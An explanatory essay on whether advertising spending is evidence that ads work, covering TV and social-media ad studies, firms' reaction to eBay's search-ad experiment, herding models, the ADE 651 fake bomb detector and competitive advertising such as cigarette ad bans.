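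### Why overspending doesn't mean that ads have no effect

There is strong evidence that most of these brands overspent at the margin. Assuming a 30% profit margin, the return on a week's ads was significantly negative, in the statistical sense, for 68% of brands and significantly positive for only 3%. Even among brands whose ads appeared to raise sales, the effect would typically have to be 5.4 times larger for a week's ads to pay for themselves.

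The study suggests that some advertising increases sales, even though the median schedule lost money. The median ROI was -57%, whereas ads with no effect would have an ROI of -100%. About 26% of brands had a positive and statistically significant elasticity, compared with the roughly 2.5% expected by chance if no brand's ads had any effect.

It is also unclear how many brands would have been better off without television ads. At a 30% margin, the return on the whole schedule was clearly positive for 12% of brands and clearly negative for 30%. For the other 58%, it could have been either. After the adjustments, the typical brand's stock of advertising varied by only about 3% of its average. That is enough to estimate the effect of advertising slightly less, but the estimate for stopping altogether depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating advertising to sales. A 2019 draft,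 *Generalizable and Robust TV Advertising Effects* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2019), put the share of brands with a profitable schedule at almost half, compared with a third in the final version. In both versions, the return on a week's ads was negative for most brands.

Keith Weed, a board member of the advertising group WPP, defended the inference from spending in *Does Advertising Actually Work?*, another Freakonomics Radio episode, saying that companies would not spend so much unless they believed advertising worked and could measure its results. These 288 brands allow a rough test of that inference. On the central estimates at a 30% margin, the advertising schedule was profitable for about a third of the brands, and the latest week's ads were worth buying for about an eighth.

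### Earlier experiments

In the 1980s, a market research company called IRI ran randomised experiments in small American towns, using cable television to show different ads to different households and recording what they bought. Lodish, Abraham and colleagues analysed 389 of these *split-cable* tests in *How T.V. Advertising Works* (1995). The average elasticity for established products was 0.05, about twice the 0.023 average that Shapiro and colleagues found. At that elasticity, the brand in the example above would still lose about half of any extra spending.

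The individual tests were weak because none could have included more than about 3,000 households. Only a third of the estimates for established products passed a lenient statistical test that a fifth would have passed by chance. Campbell's Soup had similar results from its 19 advertising experiments, most of which varied the amount of advertising. Only one produced a statistically significant change in sales, and the increase did not cover the cost of the extra ads.

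Shapiro and colleagues think television advertising may have become less effective since the 1980s. But Hu, Hayati and colleagues report in *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests* that later split-cable tests, up to 2003, suggested that ads for established products had become more effective since the mid-1990s. However, firms that saw poor results in the early tests may have stopped testing or advertising, which would leave the more successful advertisers in the later tests.

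### How publication bias inflates the average

Earlier reviews of published research reported average long-run elasticities above 0.15. At that level, the brand in the example would earn a 46% return on extra advertising, so a manager who trusted the reviews would have reason to spend more.

Part of the gap probably comes from *publication bias*, which arises when researchers or journals favour some results over others. They may dismiss a study that finds no effect as a failure, or one that finds that ads reduce sales as a mistake. To show how much this could matter, Shapiro and colleagues kept only the positive and statistically significant estimates in their 2019 draft. That left 24% of the brands and raised the median elasticity from 0.014 to 0.073.

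Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, looked for signs of this bias in 538 estimates from 40 studies. A noisy estimate has to be large to be statistically significant, so if researchers mostly report significant results, the noisiest estimates will be the largest. They found this pattern and used it to calculate what the average estimate would be without noise. This correction reduced the average short-term elasticity from 0.09 to 0.0008 and the long-term average from 0.14 to 0.03. Neither corrected average was statistically different from zero, although the long-term one came from only 42 estimates. They still found elasticities approaching 0.10 under very favourable conditions.

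In their draft, Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the bias arises partly because many academics believe advertising must be effective, since firms would not otherwise spend so much on it. If that belief influences which results are published, the published research is not independent of the spending, and anyone who relies on both is partly counting the same evidence twice.

### Returns on Facebook and Instagram

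Experiments on social media have produced more favourable results. In *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*, Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023) studied more than 200,000 American advertisers on Facebook and Instagram for a week in April 2022. Meta, which owns both platforms, withheld each campaign's ads from a random tenth of the users in the experiment and instead showed them the ad that had come second in the automatic auction for the space. The researchers counted purchases on the advertisers' websites.

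On average, each dollar of advertising brought in $3.31 of revenue. An advertiser with a 30% profit margin would make back 99 cents of that dollar, roughly breaking even, while one with a 50% margin would earn a 66% return. The true returns may be higher, because the experiment did not count purchases in physical shops or after the week ended. Several of the researchers worked for Meta and owned its stock, so they had an interest in a good result. But random assignment makes the comparison more trustworthy than most figures from an advertising platform.

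Returns varied widely around the average. When Tadelis and colleagues divided advertisers into five groups by past spending, the top group earned more than $3 of revenue per advertising dollar. The middle three groups earned about $2, so they would need a 50% margin to break even. The bottom group earned less than $1 and would have lost money on that week's online sales at any margin.

Tadelis and colleagues attribute much of this variation to learning. Older campaigns earned more than newer ones if the advertiser had updated them often, but campaigns with few or no updates showed no such clear pattern. Some of the difference could also come from unsuccessful advertisers giving up, which would leave better advertisers in the experienced group.

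The researchers also checked who was still advertising eight months later. They classed advertisers by how often each updated its campaigns and how much data it collected on its customers' behaviour. Those that ranked low on both were 31% as likely to still be advertising as those that ranked high on both. Among advertisers that ranked high on at least one, whether they continued was related to the returns they had earned. The researchers found no significant relationship among those that ranked low on both, so continued spending in that group was little or no evidence of a good return.

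Another experiment, with more than 70,000 advertisers on the same platforms, found similarly wide variation. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the median campaign spent $38.16 for each extra customer. The most efficient tenth spent less than $5.86, and the least efficient tenth spent more than $241.95. A business that earns $60 from a typical new customer would make money at the median but lose more than $180 per customer in the least efficient tenth.

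*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) compared the results of 2,226 experiments on Meta ads with the measures that firms normally use. The industry's standard measure credits a sale to the last ad that the customer clicked in the previous seven days. This measure explained only 19% of the variation in how many extra sales or other customer actions each dollar produced. Even so, it led to a different decision from the experiment in only 12–20% of campaigns.

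Some firms now measure their returns much more precisely than the advertisers in Lewis and Rao's experiments could. *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (2026) describes 24 experiments in which two advertisers switched off one type of advertising in some regions for 5 to 12 weeks. Combining the experiments on each type produced estimates with margins of error of roughly 10% to 37%. Statistical models of past sales were less reliable, because several fitted the data about equally well but implied different returns.

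### Whether the benefits come later

The television results may understate returns if advertising builds a brand over many years, because Shapiro and colleagues counted sales for only a year after each ad. When they assumed that the effect of ads faded half as fast, the median elasticity rose only from 0.0140 to 0.0145. For a week's ads to break even at the typical brand with a positive estimate, the total effect after the first year would have to be more than four times the total effect during it.

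Some ads have lasting effects. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *how and when advertising works*, Lodish found that successful television ads raised sales by an average of 18% and often had an effect for more than two years. But these ads typically began to work within six months, so an ad with no visible effect by then is unlikely to work later. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer found that most online display campaigns had only a modest effect in the four weeks after they ended. The extra visitors in that period came to 6% of the increase during the campaign.

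The objection is stronger against the estimates for whole schedules. Shapiro and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences in each brand's sales, which also removed the effect of any reputation the brand had built up over decades. If Coca-Cola stopped advertising for ten years, its sales might fall much further than their model predicts. That possibility is a reason to doubt the value of stopping altogether, but a much weaker reason to think that one more week of ads is worth buying.

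### Whether packaged goods are a special case

Shoppers already know the leading brands of soup and detergent, so they may learn little from ads. The split-cable tests support this explanation. Hu, Lodish and Krieger note in *An Analysis of Real World TV Advertising Tests* that ads for new products affected sales more than ads for established ones. Schöndeling, Burmester and colleagues (2023) reviewed 59 studies of films and video games and found an average elasticity of 0.33, or 0.20 after correcting for biases in the methods. The food delivery platform described earlier had an elasticity of 0.143, about ten times the median for packaged goods.

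The median elasticity of 0.014 therefore doesn't apply to a film launch or a new app. But a higher elasticity does not guarantee a profit, because firms in those industries may also spend more of their revenue on ads. If a film studio spends 15% of its revenue on advertising and keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, its break-even elasticity is 0.30. With an elasticity of 0.20, it would lose a third of any extra ad spending.

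### Goals other than sales

Firms may also advertise for reasons other than selling more, perhaps to impress investors or attract staff, and Shapiro and colleagues say they can't rule this out. If so, some spending that looks wasteful may be sensible, but the size of the budget is then even weaker evidence that the ads sell anything. The Facebook and Instagram experiment avoids this problem because it included only campaigns that advertisers had set up to increase purchases. Even so, the fifth of advertisers with the least past spending took in less than a dollar of revenue for each dollar they spent.

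## Why organisations keep spending after bad results

Firms that can't measure what their ads do have some excuse for wasting money on them. Their spending would be better evidence that the ads work if they stopped when someone else's measurements showed otherwise. We can check whether firms do this because eBay found that ads on searches for its own name brought in almost no extra visitors. The press covered the result widely, many other firms were buying the same kind of ad, and any of them could have switched it off in minutes.

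### How firms responded to eBay's result

eBay's researchers released a draft of their study in March 2013. *Harvard Business Review* covered it on 11 March, and the BBC and *The Economist* followed. Rao and Simonov tracked what other advertisers did next, using records from Bing that run from October 2011 to May 2015. They selected 1,148 firms that people searched for every day, that usually held the top free link on searches for their own name, and that had bought ads on those searches at some point.

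The result was more relevant to some of these firms than to others. No rivals were advertising on searches for eBay's name, but a firm with such rivals could lose about a fifth of its clicks to them if it dropped its own ad. Rao and Simonov therefore compared two groups. For 395 firms, a rival's ad appeared in the second slot on less than 20% of searches, which put them roughly in eBay's position. For another 145, a rival's ad appeared there on more than 80% of searches, so the result gave them little reason to change.

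Anything that affected search advertising in general should have affected both groups, so the researchers could attribute a gap that opened after March 2013 to the news. This method, *difference-in-differences*, is reliable only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand. They were, as both had been advertising on their own names increasingly often, with the frequency rising at nearly the same rate.

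After the news, firms with rivals kept increasing their advertising, while firms without rivals levelled off. The share of searches on which firms without rivals advertised fell by 6.8 percentage points relative to firms with rivals, or 11% of their average of about 63%. Nearly all of this drop came from firms that gave up the ads almost entirely, as eBay had, rather than from firms that only cut back.

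The best estimate is therefore that 11% of the firms in eBay's position stopped because of the news and the other 89% carried on. Rao and Simonov inferred the 11% from the comparison and did not count individual firms, so it may include some that would otherwise have started advertising again.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio. Suppose that firms always keep an ad that works, and that 89% of them keep one even after a famous experiment suggests that it doesn't. The ratio is then 1/0.89, or about 1.12. An observer who thought the ad had a 30% chance of working would raise that to only about 32.5% after seeing a firm keep paying for it.

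### What firms could have learned from their own data

A firm unsure whether eBay's result applied to it could have paused its own ads for a few weeks, which requires no programming. Such a test would appear in Bing's records as a sharp change in how often the firm advertised. Rao and Simonov counted the weeks in which that frequency rose or fell by at least 50 percentage points. These made up about 2% of weeks, or roughly one a year per firm, and became no more common after the news of eBay's result.

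Many firms already had the data they needed to estimate the effect of their ads. Of the 395 in eBay's position, 72% had sharply changed their advertising at least once during the period, whether to test their ads or because a budget ran out or a manager left. These firms could compare their visits just before and just after the change. Rao and Simonov did this for 1,081 sharp changes and found that the ads raised the probability of a visit by 2.9 percentage points on average. Randomised tests on Bing had found an effect of 1.4 to 2 points, so the comparison somewhat overstated the effect. It was still far closer than a count of clicks, which would suggest 40 points.

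The researchers then checked whether firms had acted on this information. They set aside the last few months of the data and looked at which firms were still advertising then. The size of a firm's estimated effect did not predict whether it was still advertising.

Noise could explain part of this, because most firms had made only one or two sharp changes and their estimates were imprecise. But firms with a precise estimate close to zero were just as likely to be advertising as firms whose ads clearly worked. Rao and Simonov found much the same among 97 firms whose advertising had been steady for at least three weeks before and after the change, a pattern that looks more like a deliberate test.

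### Whether firms had good reasons to continue

Some firms may have been right to keep the ads. In the earlier example of an own-name ad, each extra visit cost nearly $3, which is worth paying if the firm makes $5 from a typical visit. But this calculation depends on how many extra visits the ads bring in, so if most firms had been making it, those whose ads brought in more would have been more likely to keep them.

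A firm might also worry that rivals would start advertising on its name if it stopped. On average, rivals were 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise when the firm did not. The increase was more than 10 points for 31% of firms and more than 50 points for about 8%. Firms that faced this threat were less likely to respond to the news, so a minority had a sound reason to keep advertising.

Ads on a firm's own name do less for well-known brands, so these brands had the most reason to follow eBay's example, but Rao and Simonov found no sign that they were more likely to do so. This is evidence against the explanation that other firms kept spending because they thought eBay was too famous to be a useful guide. Firms that doubted whether eBay's result applied to them also had a reason to run their own tests, but firms did not start running more of them.

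### Managers who lose by finding out

The person who decides what a firm buys may benefit from the spending even when the firm does not. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which an agent (here, a manager) acts for a principal (the firm's owners) but has different interests. Empiricrafting points out that marketing managers' budgets help justify their pay and their staff's, so an experiment that might show the ads do nothing threatens the managers. eBay's result could have saved other firms millions of dollars, but it was probably bad news for the people who had been buying the ads.

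In *Does Advertising Actually Work?*, the economist Steven Levitt described a large American retailer that was spending almost $1 billion a year on advertising and asked him whether it worked. The firm had placed ads in every big Sunday newspaper in the country, every week, for 15 years. Levitt suggested stopping the ads in some cities and comparing sales. The executives asked if he was crazy. A summer intern had once forgotten to book the Pittsburgh ads for a month, and the chief executive had threatened to fire everyone if it happened again.

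Levitt asked what had happened to sales in Pittsburgh during that month. The executives looked at the data and told him they could see no effect. He proposed a proper experiment, and they refused again. He thought they preferred not to know, because if the ads didn't work they would have to explain why they had wasted $200 million a year for 15 years.

The firm had a lot to gain from an experiment. If the ads were useless, it could save $200 million a year, and if they worked, it would lose some sales in a few cities for a few weeks. But the executives had nothing to gain personally. If the ads worked, their jobs would go on as before, and if not, they would have to answer for $3 billion of spending.

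This is one person's account of an unnamed company, and it doesn't prove that the newspaper ads were useless. Sales in one city over one month vary enough to hide a modest effect. But the executives chose to keep paying for the ads even though they had good reason to doubt them and a cheap way to test them.

Managers can also protect a budget without lying. Rao and Simonov show how a marketing department could make its search ads look cheap by reporting them all together. Suppose a firm advertises on 1,000 searches, 200 of which include its name.

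| | Searches | Clicks | Cost | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own name | 200 | 90 | $5.40 | $0.06 |
| Other searches | 800 | 48 | $38.40 | $0.80 |
| All searches | 1,000 | 138 | $43.80 | $0.32 |

If the firm stopped advertising on its own name, it would save $5.40 and lose only about three visits. But the average cost per click in the department's report would rise from 32 cents to 80 cents. A manager whose bosses judge search ads by that average has a reason to keep the least useful ads.

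According to Empiricrafting, firms often keep running ads even after experiments have shown a very negative return. Marketing staff often defend these ads by saying that the benefits will come later or by word of mouth. They could say the same about any ad, so a firm that always accepts this defence will never drop one.

### Telling the explanations apart

Rao and Simonov could see what firms did but not why. Managers may have been protecting their budgets, they may have believed that the ads worked, or they may never have heard of eBay's result. Each explanation leads us to expect something different.

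| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Managers are protecting their budgets | Owners and finance directors stop the ads more often than marketing managers who have seen the same evidence |
| Managers wrongly believe that the ads work | Managers stop once someone shows them the results from their own firm |
| Inertia: nobody is paying attention | Firms stop after a direct warning, or when a new manager reviews the budget |
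| Managers doubt that eBay's result applies | Firms run their own tests and act on the results |

The Bing data count against the last explanation but can't distinguish among the other three. Rao and Simonov suspect a mixture of inattention and managers' incentives. They note that a finance director who read about eBay could have checked their own firm's ads with a few searches and ordered the marketing department to switch them off.

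Managers may also keep spending because of mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that every click on an ad is an extra visit. Rao and Simonov cite researchers who ran an experiment on management practices in India and concluded that its benefits came mainly from correcting managers' mistaken beliefs.

Rao and Simonov contrast advertising with medicine, where research suggests that doctors respond fairly rationally to published evidence. Better treatments benefit patients, doctors and hospitals, so doctors have less reason to resist the evidence. But doctors also have much more training in reading studies, so the contrast doesn't show whether incentives or knowledge matters more.

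The reason organisations keep spending after bad results affects whose spending is good evidence that a technology works. If the main reason is that managers protect their budgets, a shopkeeper who buys ads with her own money provides better evidence than a marketing department. If the main reason is mistaken beliefs about whether ads work, her spending may be no better a guide than the department's.

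### How copying spreads a bad choice

A firm may also buy something because other firms have bought it. This can be sensible, since the others may know something it does not. But Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that a whole population of sensible imitators can settle on the wrong choice.

In a model of information cascades, firms decide one after another whether to adopt a tool, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm has some private evidence, such as the result of a small trial, that points the right way 70% of the time. It can see what earlier firms chose but not the evidence they had. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) also assumes that a firm follows its own evidence when the arguments for and against adopting are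 equally strong.

The first firm has only its own evidence and follows it. If the second firm's evidence supports the first firm's choice, it makes the same choice. If its evidence favours the opposite choice, the two firms' evidence cancels out, and the second firm follows its own. An onlooker can therefore infer the first two firms' evidence from their choices.

Suppose the first two firms both adopted the tool. The third firm then adopts it too, even if its own evidence is unfavourable, because that evidence is outnumbered two to one. Other firms can learn nothing about the third firm's evidence from its choice, since it would have adopted either way. The fourth firm and every firm after it are therefore in the same position as the third. Economists call this an *information cascade*. If the first two firms disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

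The chance that everyone ends up copying a wrong choice follows from what happens to each pair:

- both firms have correct evidence: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- both have misleading evidence: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- they disagree, and the next pair starts again: 0.42

A cascade starts with the first pair of firms that agrees. Both firms in a pair are right with probability 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.09, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. In the original 1992 version, the chance rises to about 25% because undecided firms toss a coin. If 101 firms pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would almost never be wrong.

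On average, only three or four firms use their own evidence before the copying starts. A cascade of adoption is about 5.4 times (0.49/0.09) as likely if the technology works as if it doesn't, whether the cascade includes ten firms or 10,000.

If the ten buyers in the earlier example judge the tool separately, their likelihood ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58. But if the other nine copy the first, they would buy whether or not the tool worked, so each of their purchases has a ratio of 1 and the total stays at 1.5.

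Real people also copy each other in this way. In an earlier draft of the 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe experiments in which professional traders in Chicago followed other people's mistakes instead of their own information. They also cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

How much a firm spends can reveal more than whether it spends. Cascades form easily when the only options are yes and no, because a firm with doubts makes the same choice as an enthusiastic one. If firms can adjust their budgets freely, the doubtful firm may spend less, and others can learn from that. We may therefore learn more from ten firms with very different budgets than from ten that have all bought the same standard subscription.

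Cascades are also fragile. They rest on the evidence of a few early firms, so in the model a small amount of new public information can be enough to reverse them. eBay's experiment provided a large amount of new information about own-name ads, yet most firms in its position kept buying them. Copying doesn't easily explain this, though it may explain how the ads became popular.

### Managers who prefer to fail in company

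Managers may also copy other managers they privately think are wrong. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that a manager who wants to appear competent can have good reason to ignore useful private information and do what others are doing.

*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) summarises the argument that able managers all see part of the same truth, so they tend to agree and, when something unpredictable happens, to be wrong together. Poor managers are each misled by something different. A manager who is wrong alone therefore looks incompetent, but may just have been unlucky if everyone else was wrong too.

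An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all have the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time. Each of the others is effectively tossing a coin. Two managers at different firms must each decide whether to buy a tool, and the owners assume both follow their own evidence. One manager buys the tool, and it turns out to be useless.

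If both managers bought the tool, the owners should put the chance that their own manager is able at 46%, slightly below the 50% they started with. If the other manager turned it down, they should put the chance at 13%. A manager who doubts a tool that everyone else is buying can therefore protect his reputation by buying it anyway.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model will usually copy each other even if able managers are no more likely to agree with one another than poor ones are. This kind of herding therefore needs weaker assumptions than Scharfstein and Stein had thought.

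A manager in an information cascade would welcome better evidence because she wants to make the right choice, but one who is protecting his reputation may ignore it until enough of his peers have acted on it. As a result, a tool can remain standard in an industry even though many of the people paying for it doubt that it works.

### A bomb detector that could not detect bombs

Buyers outside advertising have also kept paying for products that failed simple tests. The ADE 651 was a swivelling aerial on a plastic handgrip, with no battery. Its British seller, Jim McCormick, claimed it could detect explosives from hundreds of metres away. Iraqi police and soldiers used it at checkpoints, often instead of searching vehicles.

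The US Army X-rayed the device in June 2009 and concluded that it had no possible means of detecting explosives. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, had tested several similar devices and found that none did better than chance. Even so, the Iraqi army's Baghdad command announced in November 2009 that it had bought another hundred.

Iraq paid up to $60,000 for each device, and one set of purchases came to $85 million, according to StrategyPage (2013). The US inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction reported in 2011 that Iraq had spent a total of $122 million, according to *R v McCormick*, a post on the blog View from LL2. As much as $92 million of that reportedly went back to Iraqi officials in bribes.

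In 2013 a British court convicted McCormick of fraud and sentenced him to ten years in prison. Seed Daily's *The deadly bomb detector fraud* reported that Iraqi forces were still using the device after the sentence, more than three years after Britain banned its export to Iraq.

Officials could have tested these bomb detectors in an afternoon, whereas statistical noise may make it hard to tell whether a retailer's advertising works. An official could hide explosives in one of ten identical boxes, ask the operator to find them, and repeat the test with the explosives hidden afresh each time. An operator with a useless device would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding them three times in a row.

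Iraqi officials relied on much weaker evidence. The interior minister credited the device with finding more than 16,000 bombs, but that figure doesn't measure how many bombs it missed or how many the police would have found by searching. A general in charge of bomb disposal blamed any failures on poor training.

Competition did not correct the mistake either, because no rival police force could replace one that wasted its budget. The officials who approved the purchases were spending public money, and some allegedly received kickbacks, so they would have profited whether or not the device could find a bomb.

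## When rivals' spending cancels out

Iraq's bomb detectors did nothing for the people who relied on them. But even a technology that does what each buyer wants can leave the buyers no better off as a group, because one buyer's gain is another's loss.

### Two firms that both advertise

Suppose two firms sell similar products to the same customers. Together they make $100 million of profit before advertising costs, and they split it evenly if both advertise or neither does. An ad campaign costs $10 million. It brings no new customers into the market but persuades some to switch, so a firm that advertises alone takes $65 million and leaves $35 million for the other. After advertising costs, the firms earn:

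| | B doesn't advertise | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't advertise** | A $50m, B $50m | A $35m, B $55m |
| **A advertises** | A $55m, B $35m | A $40m, B $40m |

If B doesn't advertise, its rival A earns $55 million by advertising and $50 million otherwise. If B does, A earns $40 million by advertising and $35 million otherwise. Advertising therefore makes A $5 million better off whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both advertise and earn $40 million each, although they would have earned $50 million each if neither had. The $20 million difference goes to whoever sells the ads. Economists call this situation a *prisoner's dilemma*.

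Neither firm is making a mistake. Both could measure their returns perfectly, have managers with no budgets to protect, and still renew their campaigns every year. Their spending would be good evidence that the ads affect what people buy, but no evidence that advertisers as a group profit from them. Opposing political campaigns and competing AI developers can be in a similar position.

### What an experiment and a ban would find

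Suppose firm A runs a holdout experiment while firm B keeps advertising. If the experiment is large enough, A will learn that its campaign raises its profit before advertising costs from $35 million to $50 million. The campaign costs $10 million, so the $15 million gain gives an ROI of 50%.

Suppose the government bans advertising in the industry. The firms still make $100 million before advertising costs, so an analyst who compares the years before and after the ban will conclude that the $20 million spent on ads added nothing, an ROI of -100%.

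Both results are correct. The experiment shows what happens when one firm stops and the other continues, which A needs to know to set its budget. The ban shows what happens when both stop. If a firm's ads cost *c*, add *g* to its own profit and take *r* from its rivals, the firm's own ROI leaves out *r*, but the industry's must subtract it:

industry's ROI = (*g* − *r* − *c*) / *c*

In the example, *g* and *r* are both $15 million. If half of A's gain came from new customers instead, *r* would be $7.5 million and the industry's ROI would be -25%. A's experiment would still show 50%, because it doesn't measure what happens to B.

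The ban also can't distinguish useless ads from ads that only move customers between firms:

| What the ads do | A's experiment: profit the ads add | Ban: change in industry profit before ad costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | None |
| Move customers between firms | $15m | None |
| Bring in new customers | $15m | Falls by $30m |

Cancellation between rivals does not explain every poor result. Most of the 288 packaged-goods brands described earlier lost money on their latest week of television ads, but those estimates came from changes in each brand's own advertising, so they already include any customers the brand took from its rivals.

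### Defending a name on a search page

eBay lost almost nothing when it dropped the ads on its own name, but no rivals were advertising there. Simonov, Nosko and Rao (2018), in *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search*, studied thousands of brands in large experiments on Bing. Where no competitors were present, a brand's ad had an effect of only 1–4%.

Competitors make the ad much more valuable. On average, a rival in the top paid slot takes about 18 percentage points of the brand's clicks, while one in the second to fourth slots takes only two or three. A brand that advertises on its own name almost always gets the top slot, because search engines favour relevant ads. If it dropped the ad, a rival could move up to that slot, and the brand would lose about 15 clicks in every 100 searches.

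If its rivals stopped bidding on its name too, the brand would be in eBay's position and could drop the ad without losing much. Most of the ad's value therefore comes from countering its rivals' ads.

Those figures came partly from comparing different brands. Simonov and Hill (2018), in *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, had a better comparison because Bing randomly shuffled the order of ads on a small share of searches. Across 1,459 popular brands, they found that rivals in the top slot took about half as much traffic as the earlier work suggested. In the version published in 2021, rivals took 6–15% of a brand's traffic when the brand's own ad was missing from the top slot and 1–2% when it was there.

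Many of the lost clicks were worth little. In the 2018 draft, about 43% of the people who clicked rivals' ads when a rival held the top slot were back on Bing within 30 seconds, compared with about 6% of those who clicked the brand's own links. The people who came back may then have gone to the site they wanted. A firm that counts every lost click as a lost customer will overestimate what its defence is worth.

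The defence also costs more than the price per click suggests. When rivals advertise below a brand's own ad, Simonov and Hill cite a price of about 23 cents per click, but a cost of between 60 cents and $1.03 for each additional click.

Rivals can try to end spending that cancels out by agreeing to stop it. *Market Effects of Sponsored Search Auctions* (Motta and Penta, 2022) describes how the American contact lens retailer 1-800 Contacts and its competitors agreed not to bid on searches for brand names. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2018 that the agreements broke competition law, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2021. Firms have more reason to make such an agreement when the ads work, because rivals' ads then take customers from them. An observer who didn't know about the agreements might have misread the drop in spending as a sign that the ads didn't work.

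Motta and Penta also modeled this market. Two firms each set a price and bid for the top link on searches for either firm's name. Some shoppers look only at the top link, while others compare both links. Without ads, the page shows the firm the shopper searched for, followed by its rival. With ads, the top link goes to the higher bidder, who pays the other firm's bid, and the second link goes to the firm the shopper searched for.

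In any equilibrium where the two firms set the same prices and make matching bids, each wins the auction for its own name and so pays to reach people who were already looking for it. The winner's link then appears twice, and its rival's link disappears.

The firms may recover some of that money from their customers. Shoppers can no longer compare the two firms on the page, so each firm can charge more, and paying for clicks pushes prices up further. Customers are worse off even though the ads haven't moved anyone from one firm to the other. In the model, customers can benefit when one firm is new and unknown. If enough shoppers compare links, the newcomer may win the auction for the established firm's name, which adds competition.

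### Pushing rivals out of mind

Car insurers spend heavily on advertising although most Americans already know their names. *Why Even Well-Known Brands Can't Stop Advertising* (Walsh, 2026) describes an experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Yifan Yang that tested what such ads do. They selected more than 325,000 visitors to one of the world's most popular websites. On a single day, 75% saw a banner ad for a car insurer and 25% saw a public service announcement.

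On the day of the ad, 0.8% of the people shown it visited the insurer's website, compared with 0.2% of the others. That is about 1,500 extra visitors from an audience of roughly 244,000. Visits to rival insurers did not change that day but fell by 11% the next. Sahni and Yang's explanation is that the ad first made people think about car insurance in general, and that when they thought about it again over the following days, they remembered the advertiser and forgot its competitors.

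The banner also had a larger effect in places where competitors had advertised on television in the preceding weeks. Those ads had made people less likely to think of the insurer, so a reminder made more difference. An insurer's experiments could therefore show rising returns because its rivals were spending more, even if its own ads were no better than before. The insurer would then have a reason to spend more, which would give its rivals the same reason.

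However, the reported results cover visits but not how many people bought a policy or what the ad cost, so we can't tell whether the campaign paid for itself. The experiment dates from 2015, according to Mercer's blog post *Auto Insurance*, and Sahni does not know whether its results apply to other industries.

Restaurant ads instead helped competitors in earlier experiments by Sahni, which Lee (2016) describes. Seeing an ad for one restaurant reminded people of similar ones, and in some cases the total benefit to hundreds of competitors was up to five times the benefit to the advertiser. Suppose a restaurant spends $10 on an ad that brings it $8 of profit and brings its competitors $40. The restaurant's ROI is -20%, while the ROI for all the restaurants together is 380%. The restaurant would stop buying the ads even though they were very effective for the group.

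A study by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, described in Marginal Revolution's *Ads as cues* (2025), found such spillovers in 20 heavily advertised product categories, with stronger effects between products that had similar ads. Researchers therefore have to measure whether rivals' ads cancel out in each market.

### Cigarette advertising bans

The United States banned cigarette ads from television and radio in January 1971. If those ads had mainly moved smokers between brands, the companies as a group should not have lost sales when the ads stopped.

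The political scientist Doron pointed out that cigarette consumption had been falling before the 1971 advertising ban and began to rise after it. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (Gallet, 1999) found that cigarette advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after 1971.

Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, asked whether the cigarette industry had been wasting money. Using annual data from 1963 to 2002, they estimated the cheapest combination of labour, materials, equipment and advertising that could have produced each year's sales. Television and radio carried about 70% of the industry's advertising before the ban on broadcast advertising, yet the cheapest combination included no television or radio advertising. They concluded that the ban had helped the companies by stopping a contest that none of them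 could quit on its own.

They acknowledge that this test is indirect. A direct test would require one company to increase its advertising while the others kept theirs at the level that was best for the whole industry. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma don't hold back in this way, so researchers rarely observe such a case.

Studies of profits have reached different results. Iwasaki and Tremblay cite a 1991 study by Eckard that found a significant rise in the industry's profits after the ban. Other researchers used *event studies*, which examine how share prices move when investors learn that a regulation is becoming more or less likely. Mitchell and Mulherin concluded in 1988 that the ban had benefited the companies, but Lamdin's *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (1999) found no evidence of a gain.

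The ban's effect on sales is also hard to isolate because other things changed with it. *Advertising bans* (Motta, 2011) explains that broadcasters had been required to give airtime to anti-smoking groups, usually about a third as much as cigarette ads received. Much of this anti-smoking publicity disappeared along with the cigarette ads, which may be why sales held up. The companies also moved money into print. *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2011) notes that their total advertising spending fell sharply at first but exceeded its earlier level within five years.

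Wider advertising bans seem to have reduced smoking. *Tobacco Advertising* uses international evidence to estimate that a comprehensive set of bans can cut tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a limited set has little or no effect. If so, cigarette ads did more than move smokers between brands.

Motta gives another reason to doubt that companies usually gain from an advertising ban. Ads that build a brand's image make similar products seem different, which lets firms charge more. In his model, a ban generally lowers profits, and raises them only if the products were already very different and the ads mostly attracted rivals' customers. He notes that companies and their trade associations are often the main opponents of such bans, which they would be unlikely to be if they expected to save money without losing anything.

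### What low industry returns show about capability

Profits can also stay flat because customers receive the benefit. If every bakery in a town buys an oven that halves the cost of baking, competition may push down the price of bread until the bakeries earn no more than before. The oven works, but an analyst who looked only at the bakeries' profits would find no return.

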